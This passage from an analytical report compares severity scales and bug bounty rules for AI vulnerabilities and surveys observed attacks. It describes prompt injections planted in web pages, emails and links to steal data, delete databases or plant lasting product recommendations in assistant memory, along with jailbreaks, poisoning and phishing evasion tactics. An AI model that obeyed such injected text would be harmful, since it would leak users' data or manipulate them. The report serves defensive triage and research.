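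This argument covers how quickly someone could attack, but a triage team also needs to know whether anyone is likely to. Attackers exploit only a minority of disclosed flaws, and Carlini and colleagues found no malicious use of lapsed domains in the two image datasets they searched, even though that attack was cheap. Even when an attack is easy, attackers may not want to use it, or they may have an easier way to get the same result.

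Teams also can't use the multiplier to rank the attacks in a typical collection of research papers, because nearly all the attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected would get 0.97. A high default is a sensible precaution when a team is deciding whether to investigate a new report, but evidence of real attacks should count for much more than 0.2 points when the team is deciding which of two confirmed flaws to fix tonight. SSVC makes exploitation a separate branch of its decision tree, so the team has to consider it.

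### Reading the number

OWASP warns that the scores are only ordinal. A higher score indicates a more serious flaw, but the step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. Analysts shouldn't average scores across findings. They should also treat scores within the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal, which means the seven critical examples are tied.

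A difference that crosses a boundary between bands, such as 6.8 against 7.2, does count. The boundaries therefore matter a lot, yet OWASP took them from CVSS even though it says AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. The formula also adds and multiplies ratings that are only rough rankings. Going from no tools to limited tools adds half a point to the sum, as does going from full logs to partial logs, but nobody has shown that the two changes are equally dangerous.

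Some of the constants are provisional. OWASP's designers agreed on the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation, and OWASP plans to adjust it once companies report how well their defences worked. OWASP argues against a lower value because agents behave in ways nobody fully anticipates, so even strong defences leave some risk. That supports a minimum, but doesn't explain why strong mitigation should cut the score by a third rather than half.

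Changes to the AIVSS formula can affect a score more than any analyst's judgement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, appeared in August but used version 0.5 of AIVSS. That version averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the factors, then applied the multipliers. In one of the paper's calculations, a base score of 8.9 leads to a result of 6.3, which implies that the factors added up to about 4.0. Version 0.8 gives 9.3 for the same inputs, which would move the flaw from medium to critical. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should therefore state the version and the inputs.

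A score can also become wrong when the agent changes. OWASP advises companies to reassess an agent whenever they add tools, models, memory or connections to other agents. If the company gave the mail assistant long-term memory, it would have to rescore flaws it had set aside when the assistant kept no data between sessions.

OWASP is drafting a version of SSVC for agents with industry and academic partners, to be used alongside AIVSS. A team would take the severity band from AIVSS and use a decision tree to choose an action that suits its circumstances. This could make up for the weak threat multiplier if the tree includes a separate question about real attacks. It would help less with the crowding of scores, because most of the ten examples would enter the tree as "critical".

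### Scores for jailbreaks

AIVSS handles jailbreaks badly when the only harm is the text a model produces. A strict analyst would give a chatbot's weapon instructions a CVSS score of 0. The AIVSS score would then depend only on the chatbot's features, so a rude joke from the same chatbot would score the same. Several organisations have proposed separate scales based on what the attacker gains.

Anthropic published an early draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after a suspension. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.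 An analyst adds up ratings on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same output today would be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. A CJS level therefore needs a date, because it can fall over time even if nothing is fixed.

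Neither CVSS nor AIVSS includes this comparison with existing tools. The comparison addresses a common weakness of jailbreak reports, which often show that a model broke a rule but not that anyone gained from it. Anthropic also lowers the rating if an expert has to pick the few useful answers out of many wrong ones. The rating is hard to check, though, because someone has to know what attackers can already do.

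The fourth question is how easily attackers could obtain the technique, so one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get a 0, while a published one gets full marks. These scores fairly reflect the immediate danger. But if a company tied rewards or deadlines to the level, it could end up treating reports from researchers who kept quiet as less urgent than reports from those who published.

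The CJS total sets a minimum level, which analysts can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. In AIVSS, a company can reduce the final score by a third by claiming strong mitigation. The CJS minimum protects researchers only partly, because the developer may still choose the four ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI laboratories listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of what they find and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

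Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which collects jailbreaks from researchers, has a scale based on different priorities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on more models and on models from more companies. It also considers retargetability, or how flexibly someone can turn the same technique to other purposes, which is close to Anthropic's second question.

0DIN rates a jailbreak as more severe when it works on many models. CJS might give the same jailbreak a lower rating for any one of those models, because an attacker who can already get the same help from the others gains less from that one. 0DIN's approach suits someone coordinating a response across the industry, who needs to know how many companies are affected. CJS is more useful to a single developer that needs to know what its own model adds to the danger.

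The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has since proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's four, so developers may be moving towards a common scale.

### Would two analysts agree?

Different analysts using a scoring system should give the same flaw similar scores, and flaws with high scores should cause more harm, or attract more attackers, than flaws with low ones. OWASP reports no results from testing either requirement alongside its formula and examples, and Anthropic reports none for its draft. AIVSS version 0.8 has existed only since March 2026, so there has been little time to see which high-scoring flaws attackers choose.

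The worked examples suggest that analysts would often disagree. In the example of gradual goal manipulation, OWASP rates user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but CVSS doesn't count interaction by the attacker. Correcting the rating to "none" would raise the base score of 2.1. The agent with the poisoned database gets a 1 for self-modification because it retrieves poisoned documents, although the definition reserves a 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. The example of missing logs bases the persistence rating on how long the bug will last, although the definition refers to the agent's memory.

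Part of the confusion is over what the ten factors describe. The definitions refer to the agent, but the scores in the examples often reflect whether a feature plays a part in the attack. The assistant in the goal manipulation example gets a 0 for tools because tool access isn't relevant to the scenario. An analyst who followed the definition would have to find out which tools the assistant has before scoring it.

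Such disagreements change the final score more when the base score is low. If two analysts differ by half a point on every factor, their sums differ by 5. With a proof of concept and no mitigation, their final scores then differ by 2.4 points at a base score of 5.0, but by only 0.3 at 9.4. A study that used mostly critical flaws would therefore find close agreement on final scores even if the analysts had understood the factors quite differently. A company could start with a small study by having two people independently score the same twenty old reports, including plenty of low and medium flaws, and comparing their factor ratings as well as their totals.

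## The rules companies use to accept or reject reports

A company's published rules determine whether it accepts a report and which team reads it. Severity scores then help the company rank the reports it has accepted. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish acceptance rules, but readers can't tell from the rules how strictly staff apply them.

Many smaller companies publish much less. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel for 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. Among the policies that named each type of attack, 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, 9 of 10 accepted model extraction, and only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks. Companies that explained their exclusions mostly wrote that the model was behaving as expected or that the report showed too little harm.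 Five said they excluded findings that nobody could reproduce consistently.

### How Microsoft rates a prompt injection

Microsoft's first bug bar for machine learning supplemented its one for ordinary software. In it, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) described nine threats, including data poisoning, model stealing and membership inference. In one example, an attacker submits antivirus software to a malware detector as if it were malware, so that the detector learns to block the antivirus software. Engineers could use the supplement to learn what to look for, but they had to consult a separate classification for severity levels.

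That classification followed in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* sets out three categories:

- Inference manipulation changes a model's response to a single request, as prompt injections and adversarial examples do.
- Model manipulation corrupts the model during training, for example by poisoning its data.
- Inferential information disclosure means working out something secret from the model's answers, such as its parameters or another user's input.

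Microsoft did not count getting text into a prompt as a vulnerability unless the text substantially changed what the model did. If only the attacker saw the result, the report was out of scope, and Microsoft asked researchers to send it to the product's feedback channel instead.

Microsoft's current rules rate the severity of a prompt injection by whose data is at risk, what the attacker can do and how many clicks the victim has to make. An injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction. The same injection is "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click at least once. An injection that only influences the model's output gets no severity level, because Microsoft assesses problems with content separately.

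The mail assistant's leak would therefore be at least important. Whether it is critical depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction, which the two CVSS analysts also disagreed about. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an older table for ordinary software, treats previewing an email as a normal, simple action that shouldn't lower the severity. Asking for a summary is much the same, so an analyst who followed that table would rate the leak critical. But the AI table requires "no user interaction" for a critical rating, and an analyst who took this literally could rate the leak important.

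For attacks that extract information, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. Microsoft rates stealing a highly confidential model as critical, but it never rates membership inference above "moderate", even for highly confidential records. That limit may be too low for the hospital example, where membership alone reveals a diagnosis, because Microsoft rates inferring a sensitive attribute of a confidential record as important. The attacker must also reach a "sufficient level of confidence", but Microsoft gives no number.

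Microsoft has also removed entries from the table. The 2023 version included extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, but Microsoft states in the current version that this is not a vulnerability. It has dropped the category for model manipulation too.

### What the other three companies pay for

OpenAI started a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) lists three areas: risks from agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans. The mail assistant's leak would belong to the first. A report qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful at least 50% of the time. For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI sets no percentage, but the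 researcher must show plausible and material harm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with suggested fixes.

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025 and pays according to the result of an attack. The maximum basic reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The same attack on a less central product, such as AI Studio, earns up to $15,000.

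Google's programme pays for a prompt injection that changes or leaks a victim's data, but not for one that only makes a model write something it shouldn't. SecurityWeek reported that the programme doesn't cover prompt injection, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed it among the flaws covered. Two Google managers had admitted that the scope of the earlier rules "wasn't always clear", and evidently the new rules can still confuse people.

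A flaw can also be worth fixing even if it earns no bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Google's condition that model theft must yield "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters." The attack that recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models would fail this test, yet Google changed its own interface because of it.

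Anthropic's public programme covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. In its policy of May 2026, Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. It also assigns some risks to the user. For example, when a user switches on the mode that lets Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edit files without asking, Anthropic considers the user responsible if other software on the computer then runs those files.

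Anthropic may close a report without rejecting the finding. The company was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, and warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can harm another user | Mainly a third party whose text reaches a victim's agent | Anyone who can harm a victim's account or data | An outsider; attacks involving insiders don't count |
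| Access | Severity falls if the victim must click | The agent must read the attacker's text | Rewards vary by product | No physical break-ins or deception of people |
| Reliability | No fixed rate, but ease of exploitation counts | At least 50% for hijacked agents | No fixed rate in the published summaries | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration |
| Persistence | Not in the AI table | Not a criterion | Has a category for lasting manipulation | Not a criterion |
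| Harm | Stolen data, or actions taken for another user | Leaks and material harm | Changed or leaked data, among others | Flaws in infrastructure and code |
| Route for jailbreaks | Same security centre, with no severity level | Occasional private programmes | Feedback button in the product | Separate email address and an application-only programme |

None of the four asks whether an attack needs white-box access. They have little reason to, because a researcher who demonstrates an attack on the live product has already shown that the necessary access was available. Requiring a demonstration on the live product works badly for poisoning, because an outsider would have to corrupt the training data of a commercial model that other people use. Anthropic, for one, forbids researchers to harm its systems. A researcher with results like those of Souly and colleagues could show that 250 documents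 were enough to poison a model trained for the experiment, but not that they had affected the company's own model.

### Lasting changes

For servers, Microsoft's older table for ordinary software rates unauthorised changes to data by whether they persist and how many customers are exposed.

| | Feature that is on by default or reaches more than 10% of users | Feature that needs special set-up and reaches fewer |
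|---|---|---|
| The change survives a restart | Important | Moderate |
| The change disappears after a restart | Moderate | Low |

In both columns of Microsoft's sample table, a lasting change is one level more severe than a temporary one. For software on a user's own computer, the gap can be two levels, from important to low. Because the table is only a sample, Microsoft's staff may not apply exactly these ratings, but the principle is easy to use.

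The AI table has no equivalent. A planted document can make an assistant remember that its user prefers a certain brand, as in the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues. The attacker has not stolen data or taken a privileged action, so an analyst could treat the result as manipulated output and give it no severity level. Under the older table, the same finding could be rated important, because someone has permanently changed a user's data without consent. When Microsoft introduced the AI classification, it explained that the existing categories still applied and gave direct changes to a model's stored weights as an example of tampering. An analyst could also treat a planted memory as tampering, but only if they think to check the older table.

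Google offers rewards for reports of persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* puts the maximum reward for this category, "context manipulation", at $5,000, a quarter of the maximum for changing an account or data. If that is right, Google pays much less for lasting attacks than for a single harmful action. That is reasonable for an attack that plants a false brand preference. It would be too little for a stored instruction that forwards every new email, although a researcher who demonstrated the forwarding could claim the higher reward for leaked data.

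Company rules cover poisoned models less now than they did in 2023. Microsoft's 2023 rules covered a backdoor if the researcher could show that it remained in the final model and that specific inputs triggered it. Google's 2023 rules accepted backdoors and poisoned training data only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. A backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious program would probably meet Google's condition, but one that makes a chatbot produce gibberish would not.

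### Testing the 50% rule

OpenAI's threshold can exclude the more harmful of two attacks because it doesn't account for how many people an attacker can reach. Suppose an attacker sends one email to each of 10,000 users of the mail assistant, and the injection works 2% of the time. About 200 users lose private data, but the attack is far below the threshold. Another injection works 60% of the time, but only against an unusual setting that 100 customers use. It meets the threshold, although it harms only about 60 people.

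There would be 200 victims only if nobody interrupted the campaign. If a spam filter recognised the email after the first 1,000 copies, there would be about 20. A company with good monitoring can therefore worry less about unreliable attacks that need many messages, but it should have evidence that the monitoring works.

OpenAI's rule also becomes harder to meet as products improve. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the first attempt 4.7% of the time on average, so fewer than one in ten can have worked at least half the time. Anthropic doesn't apply OpenAI's rule, but the same arithmetic would hold for any agent this well defended. A company that kept a fixed 50% threshold would receive fewer and fewer outside reports of the attacks that still got through.

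One argument for the rule is that triage teams are overwhelmed. Submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's programmes, more than quadrupled within three weeks in March 2026 (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). Most were false alarms or poor reports generated by AI. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme after a surge of invalid automated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*; Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

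These reports were mostly about ordinary software, and they are a better reason to require proof than to set the threshold at 50%. An invented flaw never reproduces, so a 5% threshold would also exclude it. Google responded in 2026 by asking for "concrete proof that a bug exists" and a way to reproduce it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

A better argument is that unreliable attacks take longer to check. If an attack works half the time, an analyst who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. If it works 2% of the time, ten tries will all fail in 82% of cases, and the analyst needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. At two minutes per try, five tries take ten minutes and 149 take about five hours. A researcher can save the analyst much of this time by supplying a script that runs the attempts and checks the log of sent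 mail, but someone still has to make sure the script reports the results accurately and is safe to run.

Agents also make mistakes without any attacker. If the mail assistant occasionally sends a message to the wrong address, a few leaks in several hundred attempts may have nothing to do with the planted text. A high success rate makes this explanation implausible. If the rate is low, the researcher can send the same number of harmless emails and compare how often messages leak.

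OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many attempts a researcher must make, and the number affects whether attacks near the threshold pass. In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would fall short about 38% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 30% would pass about 15% of the time.

The detailed rules may be more flexible than the announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's Bugcrowd instructions, which allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result is not a fluke. This exception would cover the 2% attack on 10,000 mailboxes, but a researcher who had read only the announcement might not submit it.

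The essay calls the 50% requirement far too strict, partly because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. The rule doesn't cover that example, because it applies to hijacked agents, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme whatever their success rate. But one success can also be enough in a hijacking, since an attacker may only want to target one particular executive.

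According to the essay, OpenAI had rewarded six reports in the safety programme, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported that OpenAI's separate security programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. The safety programme's low count could mean that the agents are hard to hijack, that few people have tried, or that the rules exclude good reports. OpenAI doesn't publish rejected reports, so outsiders can't tell which.

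A company could keep most of the rule's benefits without a fixed rate. It could require a stated number of attempts, a complete log and a comparison with harmless inputs, then set the minimum rate for each attack according to how many people it could reach and how badly it could hurt one of them. Analysts would have to use more judgement, and researchers would find the outcome harder to predict.

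### Jailbreaks and the split between teams

All four companies treat jailbreaks separately from ordinary security flaws, mainly because jailbreaks need a different kind of fix. An engineer can usually correct faulty code, but a jailbreak may require new training or better filters, and even then a reworded version may still work. In a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, OpenAI has argued that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly separate vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and need protections against large-scale misuse.

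These reasons for sending a report to a different team don't show that the problem is minor, and the companies' payments suggest that some jailbreaks matter a great deal to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety, more than three times the top reward in the public safety programme. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics. It raised this to $25,000 in 2025, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and the current maximum is $35,000, according to the forum essay.

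Researchers must apply or be invited to join these programmes, and according to the essay, both companies' current ones require a confidentiality agreement. Someone who happens to find a serious jailbreak while using a chatbot has to report it through a more general channel, which is the product's feedback function at Google and an email address at Anthropic. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't the right format for problems with content. Anthropic's policy is to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but it is unclear whether that covers messages to this address. One researcher complains that the company has not answered his emails about jailbreaks, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026).

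Splitting the work between teams can leave prompt injection unaddressed, because the attack uses a model's behaviour to cause a security problem. Suppose a researcher reports that the mail assistant obeys instructions in an email. A security analyst may read this as a complaint about the model's responses, close the report and suggest the safety address. The safety team looks for dangerous content and finds only a polite email with someone's contract attached, so the leak goes unfixed even though both teams followed their rules.

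Researchers can make rejection less likely by describing the result first. For example, "an outsider can read a user's private mail" is more clearly a security report than "the model ignores its instructions." Piao and colleagues found that companies accepted 91% of AI flaws that their policies defined by the security property at stake, such as access to data, but were much less consistent about flaws named after a technique. A company that depends on researchers to choose the right words will still miss some serious flaws found by people who don't know its categories.

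Two of the companies have tried to connect the routes. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass submissions between their programmes. At Google, a single panel considers each report under both the security and abuse rules and pays the higher reward. Neither arrangement necessarily helps with a report sent through a feedback button. Nobody knows how many reports get lost, and Piao and colleagues recommend studying which departments receive reports.

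### Proposals for common flaw reporting

A report may also reach only one of the companies that could act on it. If the mail assistant is built on another company's model, its maker can restrict what the assistant sends but can't retrain the model. The model's developer could make injections less effective for all its customers, but may never see the report. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers addressed AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI companies. They recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

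In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, with standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to send each report to every company it concerns. A researcher could describe the mail assistant's leak once on a shared form, including the number of attempts and the harm, and both companies would get the same evidence. The proposal suits jailbreaks especially well, because one technique often works on several companies' models.

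Legal protection matters because testing an AI product can break its terms of use. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mentioned AI included a promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules, compared with 18% of the others. Anthropic's promise covers people who look for vulnerabilities in accordance with its policy, but that policy puts jailbreaks out of scope while inviting people to report them by email. Researchers may therefore be unsure whether the promise covers them when they test jailbreaks.

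Wider sharing also has drawbacks. Each additional recipient makes an unfixed technique more likely to leak, and a relay that forwards everything would add to queues that are already too long. Someone would have to check each report and decide which companies it affects before passing it on. The CVE Program already does some of this for ordinary software, but its advice on imperfect filters leaves out many jailbreaks. A standard form can't make a company act on a report, but it would give both the researcher and the company a record of what the report contained, who received it and when.

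## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most of the reports a company receives come from researchers, and they show what an attacker could do to a product. To find out what attackers actually do, analysts need evidence from systems in use, such as the pages a phishing detector examined or the links in real email. This evidence is much scarcer, and most of it counts attempts because the people counting can rarely see whether an attempt worked.

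### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether attackers use adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it contained more than 1,600 reports, but only two matched a search for "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning".

They then turned to a security company that sells a detector for phishing pages. The detector combines several image models, for tasks such as matching logos and finding login forms, and sends pages to human analysts when it is uncertain. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages, looking only at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, and judged whether each screenshot could be an adversarial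 example. They stopped after finding 100 among 4,600 screenshots. The detector had been uncertain about most of the rest because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

The 100 is therefore where the researchers stopped, not a total. At the same rate, all 9,174 pages would have included about 200. The phishers had used these tactics:

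| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some phishers combined tactics. Several of the tactics interfere with software that reads text from images, and phishers have used them for decades. None requires the attacker to calculate anything from a model's gradients, whereas most research on adversarial examples involves such calculations.

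Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't prove how the phishers made these pages. A sophisticated program could have produced a blurred logo, and only asking the phishers would settle it. The team has published the 100 screenshots, so other researchers can at least check their interpretation.

A bigger problem is that all of the pages came from those the detector had classified with low confidence. An attacker with a good adversarial example would aim to have the page rated harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would have looked at such a page. The study is strong evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

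### Where Facebook's content models sit

Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author from Facebook's parent company, Meta, also describe Facebook's spam defences, which have four successive layers. The first checks for automation, and the second checks whether the poster obtained their account or access legitimately. The third checks for abnormal behaviour, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. If the earlier layers work, most of the violations that reach the fourth are small in scale and come from real users.

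The layers also share information. For example, the layer that monitors activity may set a lower posting limit for a suspected fake account. A separate component then selects the response, which can be a ban, removal of the post, a test to prove that the user is human, or waiting.

Suppose a researcher reports that a slightly altered image gets past Facebook's nudity classifier. A spammer exploiting this would still need many working accounts and a way to post from them without looking automated. Someone with an ordinary account who wants to post one image has already passed the first three layers of defense. The report is therefore more urgent if a single post can do serious harm than if the attacker needs thousands of posts. The study has no figures for how many attacks each layer stops, so a team can use it to correct their picture of the system but not to measure how well the system works.

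### Gartner's forecast for 2022

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Their own two searches of the AI Incident Database in 2022 found a far smaller share, at most eight relevant reports among more than 1,600, or about 0.5%. Those reports cover AI failures rather than cyberattacks, so this isn't a direct test. Still, if nearly a third of all cyberattacks had been of these kinds, security companies would have made them a priority, and that same year the head of AI at Sophos was explaining why adversarial examples were not one.

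The forecast almost certainly failed in the sense that would have mattered for planning. It would look more accurate under a very broad definition of an adversarial example, which could include any word a spammer misspells to get past a learned filter. Spam is extremely common, but spammers were doing this long before 2020, and a definition this broad would give a company no reason to buy new defences. Nobody can say how far off the forecast was without agreed rules for what counts as an attack and a count of all attacks to divide by.

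### Prompt injection on the public web

Indirect prompt injection is easier to observe, because anyone can search public web pages for text addressed to AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They checked 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases typical of such injections, and added matches from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines. After discarding tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they were left with 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

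Injections were rare in the Common Crawl part of the sample, the only part that can give a rate, although Khodayari and colleagues call them widespread. The injections appeared on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight in a million, and on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

| Purpose of the text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
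| Preventing reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections had more than one purpose. Thirteen, fewer than one in a thousand, were meant to steal data. Nine of those targeted only the system prompt, and Microsoft no longer treats its disclosure as a vulnerability. Another 157, counted under disruption, contained commands to do things such as delete a database.

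About 80% of the injections were in material from the website's own operator, so many of the "attackers" are probably people who don't want AI companies copying their pages. Khodayari and colleagues classify attempts to make a model produce nonsense as offensive, but a site owner trying to spoil a scraper's data would probably consider that self-defence.

These texts can stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This figure overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because a search on one date is more likely to find long-lived ones. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections written into ordinary page elements were gone.

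Researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which parts a human visitor can't see. For closed commercial models, it was 0.6% across all formats. In six runs, a model flagged the injection and followed it anyway. The overall rate was low partly because some models failed when the page was too long, which doesn't show that they could resist the injection.

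Together, the two results suggest that an agent reading random pages from the archive would follow roughly one injected instruction per eight million pages, and the outcome would usually be nonsense. This assumes eight affected pages per million and a 1.6% chance of obeying. But agents don't read random pages, and an attacker can refine the text and then put it where agents are likely to read it, such as in a product review or a job application. A company can therefore use this estimate to judge its accidental exposure, but not its risk from a targeted attack.

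Google published the results of a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026 and also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few injections were designed to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google saw few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be a clear trend. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's findings, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. That may turn out to be right, but a percentage increase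 without the counts is weak evidence for it.

The two searches support each other less than they seem to, because both used the same archive, which leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and both began with known phrases. Both would have missed an attacker who used unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for this reason.

### The same web seen by a security company

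*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming picture. It draws on data from the company's own security monitoring and describes twelve cases. On one page, a seller of fake "military glasses" hid 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. In other cases, attackers tried to make an agent buy running shoes, take out a paid subscription or send them $5,000.

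Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's data, but only about 1% of the injections found by Khodayari and colleagues contained destructive commands. Both figures could be correct, because a security company's monitoring probably picks up more malicious pages than a general crawl does, and the two teams defined their categories differently. Unit 42 gives percentages without a total, so 14.2% could mean a handful of pages or hundreds.

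Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which injections succeed. A page with a hidden instruction to delete a database is therefore "critical", even if no agent with database access has ever read it. In a CVSS score or a bug bar, "critical" describes what a flaw in a real product allows, so a triage team that put both kinds of "critical" in one queue would be ranking reports by two different measures.

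Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now "actively" weaponising the technique, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the advertisement checker succeeded against a deployed system. These can both be true, since a scammer can try an attack for months without success. The twelve cases are most useful as a list of attackers' goals, which include payments and approval for scams as well as the data theft that researchers usually demonstrate.

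### Links and email

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. The companies used links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, and put some of these links behind buttons offering an AI summary. The prompt tells the assistant to remember the company and recommend it later. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

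The effect varied between assistants and over time. Fifty prompts could have many victims or few, because one may be in thousands of emails and another in a single email that nobody opened.

These companies wanted customers, and most would probably not consider themselves attackers. Yet they were trying to plant a preference in an assistant's memory, as Pulipaka and colleagues had done in the laboratory. An analyst using Microsoft's AI table could therefore leave this attack without a severity level, even though it is one of the few lasting attacks that anyone has counted in real use.

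The count covers a related but different problem from the mail assistant's, because a user had to click a link in these cases, whereas the mail assistant reads the attacker's text by itself. In July 2026, Microsoft announced that its mail filter for some business customers would detect and block emails containing instructions for AI assistants, including attempts to steal data (Microsoft, 2026). The launch shows that Microsoft takes such emails seriously, but not how many there are. The filter could eventually provide a count, though only of the emails it detects.

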